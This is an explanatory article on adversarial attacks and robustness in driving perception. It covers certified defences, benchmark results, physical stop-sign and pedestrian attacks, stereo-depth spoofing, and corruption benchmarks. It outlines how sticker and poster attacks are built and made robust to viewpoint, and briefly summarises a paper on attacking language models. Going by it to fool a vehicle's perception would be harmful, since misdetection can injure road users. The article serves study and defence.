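Testing a network with attacks can only set an upper limit on its robustness, so guaranteeing a minimum level requires a proof. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave such a proof for a method that works with any classifier, however large.

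The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs all of them through an ordinary classifier f, and returns the most common answer. In the ideal case of infinitely many copies, this defines a new, smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for each pixel value. Let p_A be the probability of the winning class under this noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the image shorter than R can alter the answer of g, where

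R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Length here is the measure that Szegedy and colleagues minimised. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left.

Suppose that σ is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and that the classifier answers "pedestrian" for 90% of the noisy copies. The runner-up can have at most 10%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28,

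R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, which limits how many votes can change. In the worst case, a change of length 0.3 lowers the share for "pedestrian" from 90% to about 75%, and a change of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where another class could win. The proof doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it holds even against an attacker who knows every weight.

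The guarantee covers only small changes, though. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 0.64 shifts each value by less than half a brightness step. Researchers commonly test ImageNet networks against changes of up to four steps in every value, which can far exceed this length. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct answers for 49% of test images against changes of length 0.5, with a classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 67%. For length 3, they guaranteed only 12%, with a classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 44%. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but makes the images harder to recognise.

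It is also slow. Nobody can calculate the voting probabilities exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, accepting a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. A prediction without a radius needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but a car's camera may deliver a new frame every 0.1 seconds. Even with faster chips, the car would still have to run its network 100 times per frame.

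Formal verification analyses the network's calculations instead of sampling its answers. Katz and colleagues introduced an early example, Reluplex, in 2017 for networks made of linear pieces, the kind that Sotoudeh and Thakur studied. Within one piece, a program can check exactly whether an allowed change alters the answer, but each additional unit can double the number of pieces to check. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 unit outputs, and that even these networks needed a kind of training that limited what they could learn. In their survey *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, Yan and Yin (2025) still single out adversarial training and randomized smoothing as the two promising defences.

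### How robust are the best networks now?

Researchers needed a common test because developers could otherwise test their defences against weak attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) set out a checklist that called for attacks tailored to the defence, several kinds of attack, and a check that each had run long enough. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks from 2020, became popular as a response to that advice, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Two of its attacks are versions of PGD, and a third searches for the nearest point at which the network's answer changes. The fourth uses no gradients, so a defence cannot stop it just by hiding them. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* still described AutoAttack as the standard tool.

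RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The table shows how results on CIFAR-10 have changed, using Mądry and colleagues' budget of 8 brightness steps. The first four rows come from a late 2020 version of RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. The last comes from Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy is lost in making networks robust.

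| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Best in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best in Bunzel's 2026 study | 93.6% | 75.28% |

Networks have slowly become more resistant, but the best one still fails on one image in four. None of the 98 networks that Bunzel counts in this category is newer than 2024. The lack of newer networks may reflect a loss of interest as much as a technical limit, because many researchers have moved on to attacks on language models.

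More computing power alone seems unlikely to close the gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitted curves to the results. Their best network learned from 300 million artificial images and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, then a record. From the curves, they predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The estimate extends the curves far beyond the experiments and assumes the training methods of 2024, so better methods could change it.

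Bartoldson and colleagues then asked people to label images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that people would score only about 90% on the full set of attacked images, because roughly one image in ten no longer looked like its original class. A fairer target for networks, which now score 75%, is therefore 90% rather than 100%.

The human study was small, and its attacks were designed to fool a network. Attacks designed to fool people might lower the human score. Even so, the gap between people and machines, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* called "astonishingly large" in 2019, is now much smaller on this test for the best adversarially trained networks. It is still that large for ordinary networks, which score zero.

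### What does robustness cost on ordinary images?

Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by about eight percentage points. This may be because the network learned to ignore the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described, and so lost useful information.

Papers on robustness rarely report how accurate the same design is under normal training, so Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. Where Bunzel found a figure for exactly the same architecture, the robust networks were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they were on average 14 points less accurate.

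The usual reply is that more data and larger networks reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy, and the leaderboard results support this. Two robust networks of the same large design appeared in October 2020, one trained with additional images and one without. The network with additional images had higher ordinary accuracy (91.10% compared with 85.29%) and higher accuracy under attack (65.87% compared with 57.14%). Robustness and accuracy would not rise together if they were simply in conflict. In Bunzel's comparison, one robust ImageNet network outscored its ordinary counterpart by 0.39 points, although some of the ordinary networks came from older training recipes, which may have made the robust ones look better.

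Even with more data and larger networks, training for robustness still reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The most robust CIFAR-10 network mislabels 6.4% of them, about 13 times the 0.5% that the best ordinary network mislabels, though part of this difference comes from architecture and training data. Training also takes more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each step of a common form of adversarial training requires nine times as much as an ordinary training step.

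Whether to train a vehicle's network this way depends on how likely an attack is. The car would make the additional errors on every drive but would benefit only when someone had altered what its camera sees. These figures give developers a reason to measure the increase in errors for a pedestrian detector, but they don't show how large it would be, because they come from small photographs with one label each.

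### Is the problem becoming harder to study?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, call small changes to images a "toy" problem that researchers have largely failed to solve in a decade. They argue that the field has since moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. An attack on an image classifier has a numerical limit on how much the image can change, and it succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. With a large language model, the attacker can write anything, and people may disagree about whether the answer is harmful. Human attackers still outperformed automated methods, so developers had no equivalent of PGD to train against. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes tests hard to repeat.

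Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that the field is finally working on real security problems, which were always harder than the artificial one. Another is that newer language models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true for typical attacks but see little improvement against the strongest, and they warn that poor tests make progress hard to judge. They recommend that scientific work on attacks and defences focus on narrow, well-defined problems.

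Vehicle perception avoids some of these difficulties, because a missed pedestrian is an error under any definition. But researchers must still decide what limits to assume on an attacker's changes. Rando and colleagues say that resistance to small pixel changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, and someone who puts a sticker on a road sign need not keep the changes within eight brightness steps.

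## Do the attacks work on real objects and real driving systems?

An attacker at the roadside can change the objects in front of a car's camera but not the pixels it produces. The printer, the light, the lens and the car's movement all alter a printed attack pattern before it reaches the network. Until 2016, researchers who attacked neural networks avoided these distortions by feeding altered image files straight into the network.

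### Printed photographs

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) altered ImageNet photographs to fool a classifier, printed them, photographed the pages with a phone, and ran the same classifier on the new photos. They did nothing to help the alterations survive printing and photographing. Each experiment used 102 images, photographed in normal indoor light with the phone pointing roughly straight at the page.

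With the fast gradient sign method and perturbations of up to 16 brightness steps, the classifier got 36% of the photographed adversarial images right, compared with 80% of the photographed originals. Printing and photographing undid only about one in eight of the successful attacks. A more refined attack, which took many small steps towards the class that the network considered least likely, survived this process less well. It cut accuracy on the digital files to 1%, but accuracy recovered to 60% after printing and photographing.

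Of the three attacks Kurakin and colleagues tried, the one that worked best on digital files was the least effective on printed images. They think the refined attack depended on fine patterns of pixel values, which a camera easily destroys. In separate tests, blur, noise and image compression undid up to 80–90% of the multi-step attacks, while changes in brightness and contrast undid far fewer.

The printed images also fooled a phone app that ran a different network, so attacks could transfer between networks even through a camera. But Wiyatno and colleagues point out that such printouts seem to work only directly in front of the camera, with little variation in light, distance or angle. As a car approaches a road sign, the sign grows from a few pixels to a large shape in the camera image, and the viewing angle keeps changing.

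### Do the attacks survive a change of viewpoint?

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested altered stop signs on YOLO, a widely used detector, rather than on a classifier. To give the attacks a good chance, they allowed changes of up to 51 brightness steps, which are easy to see. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to viewing a full-size sign from a few metres away.

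At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by a multi-step attack. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones. Lu and colleagues concluded that the extra distance had made the attack ineffective. But YOLO already missed most of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so the attack had few detections left to prevent.

One attack even grew stronger with distance, probably because its pattern was coarser and stayed visible from further away. Signs altered with the fast gradient sign method to fool a separate sign classifier also affected YOLO. Its detection rate fell from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres, and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. The results therefore support a narrower claim, which Lu and colleagues also make, that a given pattern works best at one distance.

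Lu and colleagues then fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely made a mistake. In one run it mistook the sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others, so a car that took a majority vote over the frames would still have stopped. They asked whether anyone could design a change that works from most viewpoints. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

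*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) answered the question for classifiers. Its method, expectation over transformation, looks for a single change δ that works on average over many views:

minimise over δ: E over t of [ L(t(x + δ), wrong label) ]

Here t is a randomly chosen change of view, such as a rotation or a change in distance or lighting, and L is the loss for the label the attacker wants. A fine pattern that works only from half a metre away scores badly on this average, so the search discards it. The researchers made three-dimensional objects this way, and classifiers mislabelled them from a wide range of viewpoints.

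Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar idea to full-sized road signs. They averaged over both simulated changes and real photographs of signs taken under different conditions. They altered only the sign itself, since an attacker cannot control the background, and used only colours that a printer can reproduce. One version was a poster covering the whole sign with a faint pattern. Another was a set of black and white stickers resembling graffiti or abstract art, which passers-by would probably ignore.

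The researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and angles of up to 60 degrees. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the specific wrong label they had chosen, a speed limit. They also filmed some signs from a car approaching at up to 20 mph (32 km/h), and classified every tenth frame.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success from fixed positions | Success from a moving car |
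|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern on a poster | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | not reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | Mostly German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

These numbers made the altered stop sign famous, but they come from tests of two classifiers that the researchers had built and whose weights they knew. The researchers did not test a driving system. They recorded the sign with a smartphone in a car and cut it out of each image by hand before classifying it. When they cropped the images less carefully, the wrong label they had chosen appeared 70% of the time on one classifier and 60% on the other, although the label was still wrong at least 90% of the time. All the photographs from steep angles were taken from 10 feet or closer, and those from farther away were within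 15 degrees of straight on.

Lu's group replied in October 2017 with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. By December, three of its four members had made patterns that did fool detectors, described in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues had also extended their own method to YOLO by then. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign recognition system, using altered speed limit signs in real driving conditions.

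An attacker could also alter the camera instead of the objects. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposed putting a dotted sticker on the lens, because changing every object of interest is laborious and people can see the changes. The attacker would need access to the car to apply the sticker.

### From a missed frame to a missed stop

A car may still stop at a sign that its network misses in most frames. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for the AI components of driving systems. Only 25.4% of the work they counted included a system-level test, which checks whether the whole vehicle behaves wrongly. For camera-based object detection, the most studied target, the share was 7.4%. It was 100% in research on attacks against drones and 94% for speech recognition.

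Cost and safety are two reasons for the gap. Shen and colleagues put the price of a test vehicle at about $250,000, and road tests are dangerous because most of these attacks aim to cause dangerous behaviour. They built a shared simulation platform instead and tried stop-sign attacks under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the detector often contradicted the results for the whole car.

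Much of the difference comes from tracking. A typical tracker accepts an object after it has appeared in a few frames in a row, and drops it only after it has been missing for a set number of frames. If an attack hides a stop sign in 60% of frames, and each frame is independent of the others, the chance that the sign is hidden in all of a particular run of six frames is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. For a run of 40 frames, which is two seconds at 20 frames per second, the chance is about one in 750 million. Under the same assumption, even an attack that works in 98% of frames would hide the sign throughout a particular run of 40 only about 45% of the time.

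Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested three published stop-sign attacks on four detectors. They printed the altered signs, placed them beside a real road, and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres. From the films they calculated how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then ran a complete driving system in a simulator and randomly deleted its stop-sign detections to match the measured rates. The system included a tracker, a planner from the driving software Apollo, and speed control from another package, openpilot.

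The simulated car approached at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), with ten runs for each combination. At speeds where the car stopped reliably for an unaltered sign, none of the attacks made it cross the stop line, though the best attack had a success rate of 71.2% when measured on single frames.

That attack adapted Eykholt and colleagues' method to target the YOLO v2 detector, and its measured results show how misleading the single-frame figure was.

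| Distance to the sign | Unaltered sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The detector could not find even an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres, but the attack's average success rate counts every miss at that distance as a success. An unaltered sign would score about 66% on the same measure. The attack made a clear difference only in the last ten metres. By then the tracker had already accepted the sign, and a car travelling at 25 mph needs about ten metres to stop.

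The result depends on the car's braking and tracking settings. Wang and colleagues repeated one attack at 35 mph with gentler braking, so the car had to start braking farther from the sign, where the sign appears smaller and is harder to detect. The attack then caused violations in 20% of runs with a tracker that dropped objects after six missed frames, and in 50% with one that dropped them after five. With hard braking, it caused no violations with either tracker.

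The simulation may also overstate how well tracking works. It deleted each detection independently of the one before, but the car travels about half a metre between frames, and a pattern that fools a detector from one position will probably still fool it from half a metre closer. Misses on a real road would then come in longer runs.

The published attacks failed, but others may succeed. Wang and colleagues designed new patterns for the stretch of road where the car has to decide to brake, which the earlier attacks had ignored. Violation rates rose by around 70 percentage points on average. One pattern made the car run the stop sign in every trial at 35 mph, but in only 10% of trials at 25 mph. The researchers knew the weights of the networks they attacked, and they did not drive a real car.

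The reassuring result for stop signs did not hold for pedestrians. An existing attack, a pattern printed on a T-shirt, led the simulated car to hit the wearer in 47% of runs on average, and the redesigned pattern raised this to 82%. With the two newer detectors, the existing pattern caused no collisions at 25 mph, but at 35 mph it caused them in 80% and 60% of runs.

### Tests on production cars

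The same research group then tested the stop-sign attacks on commercially available cars. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they named five candidates without saying which four they had used: a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra, a Mazda CX-30 and a Hyundai Tucson.

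The researchers recreated three published attacks that hide signs and made each one for two publicly available detectors, relying on them to transfer to the cars' own systems. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits (one car recognised both), so there were 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h), on the sunny roof of a car park.

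Every car recognised the unaltered signs every time. The attacks failed in every run for 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in all three runs for the other two. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. One attack failed in every run, although its original paper reported that it had a transfer rate of 89.8% and had fooled an unnamed commercial car.

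Both successful attacks were against the stop-sign recognition of the same car. One of them had the lowest transfer rate in the original papers, 18.9%. A commercial system can therefore be easier to fool than the networks researchers test attacks on. Wang and colleagues could not establish why this system was easier to fool, and they reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

They also found, unexpectedly, that three of the four systems kept a hidden sign in memory until the car had passed its position. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Ordinary tracking drops a lost object within about three seconds.

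Such a memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car has five separate chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, and an attack works half the time at each. To hide a real sign, the attack must work all five times, and the probability of that is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. To make the car register a sign that isn't there, the attack has to work only once, and the probability of that is about 97%. When Wang and colleagues allowed for memory in their own measurements on ordinary detectors, the average success rate of hiding attacks made for a different network fell from 39% to 13%. The success rate of one attack that creates false signs rose to 64%.

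They suggest that memory may be a major reason why the attacks failed on the cars, but their results count against it as the main explanation. The only car without a memory resisted every attack, and the only car that was fooled did remember stop signs. Poor transfer to the cars' unknown networks seems a simpler explanation for most of the failures, with memory as an additional obstacle.

The test also does not establish how a car would have driven, because an attack counted as a success when the dashboard failed to show the sign. The researchers ran each combination only three times, although the results within a combination never varied. Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of those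 brands. Shen and colleagues describe detailed maps as the basis of almost everything driverless taxis do, and a map that includes stop signs could make up for a hidden one.

The average of 6.7% also understates what a determined attacker could do. Someone targeting a particular car model could rent one, as the researchers did, and try patterns until one worked. For the vulnerable car, two of the six patterns hid the stop sign every time.

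### Patterns that mislead depth estimation

Stop signs are a narrow target, and recent work has turned to other parts of perception. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, attacked stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two images taken from slightly different positions. The nearer an object is, the more its position differs between the two images. If the cameras are a distance B apart, the focal length is f pixels and the object shifts by d pixels, its distance is

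Z = f · B / d

Small errors in d cause large errors in the estimated distance of faraway objects. With cameras 12 centimetres apart and a focal length of 700 pixels, an object 20 metres away shifts by 4.2 pixels. If the software matches the wrong points and finds a shift of 2.1 pixels, it places the object 40 metres away.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues caused errors of this kind with simple repeating patterns, without adversarial machine learning. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, which affects how the software matches the two images. On a popular commercial camera, the ZED2, an attacker could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer. Three deep learning models for depth estimation had a similar weakness. The researchers also tested a system that combines stereo images with lidar.

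In a real-world driving test, an attack lasting half a second triggered emergency braking in a popular driving framework. The evidence for speeds of up to 40 km/h comes from the CARLA simulator. Existing defences did not help, so the researchers proposed one that uses how well the two images match to detect and suppress false depths.

This attack gets around some of the protection that tracking gives a stop sign, because a brief false alarm is enough to cause unnecessary braking, whereas hiding a sign requires keeping it out of the car's list of objects until the car reaches the braking point. A car that brakes hard for no reason can be hit from behind.

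### Would anyone attack a car this way?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that researchers who study an attack in the name of security should give at least one convincing example of a real situation in which someone would use it. The paper says research should also anticipate hypothetical threats, but should lean towards situations that resemble real ones.

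The standard test from the previous section, in which no pixel may change by more than eight brightness steps, is a poor model of an attack on a car. The attacker would have to intercept the image between the camera and the network. Anyone with that much access could replace the whole image or interfere with the brakes, so they would have no reason to stay within eight steps.

Altered objects are easier to justify as a threat, because anyone on a pavement can reach them. But a vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign could cover or remove it, which would work on every car and every human driver. People still see a stop sign when it has a sticker on it, so the sticker may stay in place for longer and affect only automated vehicles. Those advantages would matter to someone who wanted to harm a particular company or avoid discovery, but there are far fewer such people than vandals in general.

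The attacker also has to know enough about the target. Eykholt and colleagues justified using the network's weights by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a vehicle's systems. Seven years later, in their study of production cars, Wang and colleagues wrote that there was still no effective general way to do this for commercial sign recognition. In two-thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues reviewed, the attacker was assumed to have full knowledge of the system.

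Another reason to study these attacks is that they search for inputs that make a network fail, and so may find faults that ordinary test images would miss. On this view, the attacks matter even if no one would ever put the stickers on a sign, because the same fault might cause an accident by chance.

Some of the evidence supports this. Railings, fences and other repeating patterns are common on streets, so a stereo camera could plausibly misjudge depth without anyone intending it. The simulation of stop-sign attacks also applies to ordinary failures, because it used only the attack's detection rates at different distances. Fog or low sun that produced the same rates would lead to the same simulated driving. The collisions with pedestrians therefore indicate how reliably a detector must work, and at what range, whatever causes it to miss someone.

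The argument is weaker for tiny pixel changes. Random changes of the same size are almost harmless, so an attacker's precise pattern will hardly ever occur by chance. Its existence is therefore weak evidence of how often a network will fail in traffic. A developer more worried about accidents than attackers would learn more from testing the network on the fog, blur and unfamiliar objects that a car meets.

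## Can a network cope with, or at least notice, unfamiliar images?

A classifier must assign one of its listed labels to every image, even one that shows nothing. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) tested how confident networks are about such images. It used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps a new one if the network gives it a higher confidence for some class than it gave any earlier image. One version changed individual pixels and produced images like television static. Another built images from formulas that favour symmetry and repetition, and produced regular patterns. The researchers had hoped the algorithm would produce recognisable pictures.

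Within 50 rounds, a network that classified handwritten digits was at least 99.99% confident that images of static were digits. AlexNet, the ImageNet classifier from the 2013 experiments, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, its median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although its confidence passed 99% for 45 of them. With the regular patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for real photographs. The patterns often contained a feature typical of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball".

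Nguyen and colleagues think this happens because a classifier learns the boundaries between classes, not what the members of each class look like. It labels everything on the "pedestrian" side of a boundary as a pedestrian, including images unlike any in the training data. Its confidence in those images can be very high because they are far from the boundary. The network estimates p(y | x), the probability of a label given the image, but not p(x), the probability of the image itself.

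"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" tested whether networks could learn to reject fooling images if they were retrained with an extra class for them. For digits, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference. For ImageNet, the network's median confidence in newly generated fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, made with the same kind of formulas, into the new class. It had apparently learned to detect the style of these images rather than whether they were meaningful.

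Nguyen and colleagues mention that someone might exploit such images against driverless cars. Accidents are the broader worry, because cars regularly encounter things that were not in their training data, and high confidence does not prove that an object belongs to a known class. The evolved patterns came from a long search, so they are little guide to how often networks give unfamiliar images high confidence by chance. But in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a digit classifier, and its average confidence was 91%.

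### Blur, noise and weather

Much of what is unfamiliar on the road is an ordinary object in poor conditions. To measure how well classifiers cope, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C. They took ImageNet's validation photographs and applied 15 artificial corruptions:

- three kinds of noise
- blur from poor focus, frosted glass, camera motion and zooming
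- snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- changed contrast, local stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of every photograph. Developers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a network handles conditions absent from its training data.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network's errors with AlexNet's. Let E(s, c) be the share of images that a network mislabels under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

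CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

If AlexNet mislabels 80% of the foggy images on average and another network mislabels 60%, the second network's corruption error for fog is 75%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of a network's corruption errors over all 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

A second measure, the relative mCE, subtracts each network's error on clean images from its error on corrupted ones. It shows how much accuracy a network loses to the corruptions, again compared with AlexNet.

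| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted photographs, but only because it made fewer errors on all photographs. The corruptions reduced its accuracy slightly more than they reduced AlexNet's. ResNeXt-101, a larger network, did better on both measures.

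Scores have improved much since then. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 19.6 on ImageNet-C for a network with about seven billion weights, the lowest (best) figure in its comparison. But *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that modern networks are trained on huge collections of web images, which already include blurry, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. A good score may therefore come from having trained on similar images.

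To test this, Li and colleagues designed six distortions that rarely appear on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people on 16 broad classes. The models' accuracy was much lower than on ImageNet-C and varied more, which supports the researchers' suspicion about that test. However, the best models matched or beat the best people, so familiarity with the distortions does not fully explain recent progress. The comparison may favor the models, because the researchers deliberately chose distortions that people also find difficult.

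Large models can still be sensitive to small edits to an image. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Meta on images altered by nine kinds of everyday edits, including compression and changes in brightness. It found the models "generally non-robust". The edits changed the models' internal descriptions of the images and could lower accuracy in tasks that relied on those descriptions.

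It makes no difference to a carmaker whether a network handles fog because it generalises well or because it trained on fog. But the network has to generalise to handle conditions that nobody thought to include in the training data.

### What weather does to detection on the road

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues applied the same 15 corruptions to object-detection datasets, including Cityscapes, which contains street scenes from German and neighbouring cities. They measured average precision, which combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100.

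They also tested more realistic conditions. One test added simulated fog thick enough to block about 95% of the light from an object 150 metres away. Others used real images from BDD100K, a collection of American driving videos, to test detectors trained only on clear-weather images or only on daytime images. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding training images repainted in the style of random paintings, which makes surface texture a less reliable clue.

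| Test images | Ordinary training | Repainted images added |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, unaltered | 36.4 | 36.3 |
| Cityscapes, average of 15 corruptions | 12.2 | 17.2 |
| Cityscapes, dense simulated fog | 18.7 | 26.2 |
| BDD100K, clear weather | 27.8 | 27.7 |
| BDD100K, snow | 23.6 | 24.2 |
| BDD100K, day | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| BDD100K, night | 21.5 | 22.5 |

The artificial corruptions lowered the detector's score by two-thirds, whereas real snow lowered it by 15% and real darkness by 28%. Rain had almost no effect, but many of the "rainy" photographs showed only wet roads. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that results on artificial corruptions carry over to real conditions, because the repainted images helped in every case. But the gains were much smaller on real photographs, about 3% in snow and 5% at night, compared with 41% on the artificial corruptions.

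They also found that the amount of change to an image's pixels is a poor predictor of how much detection suffers. Scattered bright and dark specks alter only a few pixels but can harm detection far more than fog, which alters the whole image but keeps its local structure.

Newer tests corrupt lidar data as well as camera images. *RoboFusion* (2024) credits Dong and colleagues with designing 27 such corruptions in 2023 and applying them to public driving datasets. One result is nuScenes-C, a corrupted version of a dataset recorded with six cameras and a lidar. *MambaFusion* (2026) compares nine detectors on it, again by average precision.

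| Sensors | Detectors compared | Simulated snow | Simulated fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 2 | 5 and 6 | 28 and 33 |
| Lidar only | 2 | 28 and 56 | 24 and 44 |
| Cameras and lidar | 5 | 53 to 67 | 53 to 67 |

Simulated snow left the camera-only detectors almost useless, but detectors that used both cameras and lidar kept working. The detector from *MambaFusion* scored 74.9 on clean data, 65.2 in snow and 66.5 in fog, and lost only about one point to motion blur. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) finds that detectors using both sensors lose more accuracy when the lidar data is corrupted than when the camera images are.

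Results on clean data also do not show which detector will cope best with corrupted images. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested 30 camera-based models under eight corruptions, and models with similar scores on clean data differed widely on corrupted data. Sparse4D beat the older DETR3D on clean data but kept a smaller share of its performance under every corruption.

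The value of these tests depends on how realistic their simulated weather is, and real snow can behave differently. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, ran five lidar detectors on recordings of real snowfall from Michigan and Canada, and the detectors found cars more accurately in heavier snow. Falling snow still did some harm in the Michigan data, where removing its laser points raised average precision by about 6.7 points, but removing them made almost no difference in the Canadian data. Even after this filtering, detection improved with heavier snowfall in both places.

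This seems to be because cars in the heavier snow returned more laser points. Yang and Bos suggest, but have not yet confirmed, that settled snow makes a car larger and reflects light back more evenly than bare paint. Most simulations add falling snow but not settled snow. The study covered only cars and compared heavy snow with light snow, so it does not show that cars are easier to detect in snow than in clear weather, or that pedestrians become easier to detect.

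### Using confidence to detect the unfamiliar

If a car cannot handle an unfamiliar image, it could at least recognise the problem and slow down. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a very simple way to do this in 2016, and according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". They use the network's highest softmax value as a score:

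score(x) = max over k of p(y = k | x)

If the score falls below a chosen threshold, the software treats the image as unfamiliar. The method needs no extra training. It relies on networks tending to be less confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones, even when that confidence is still too high.

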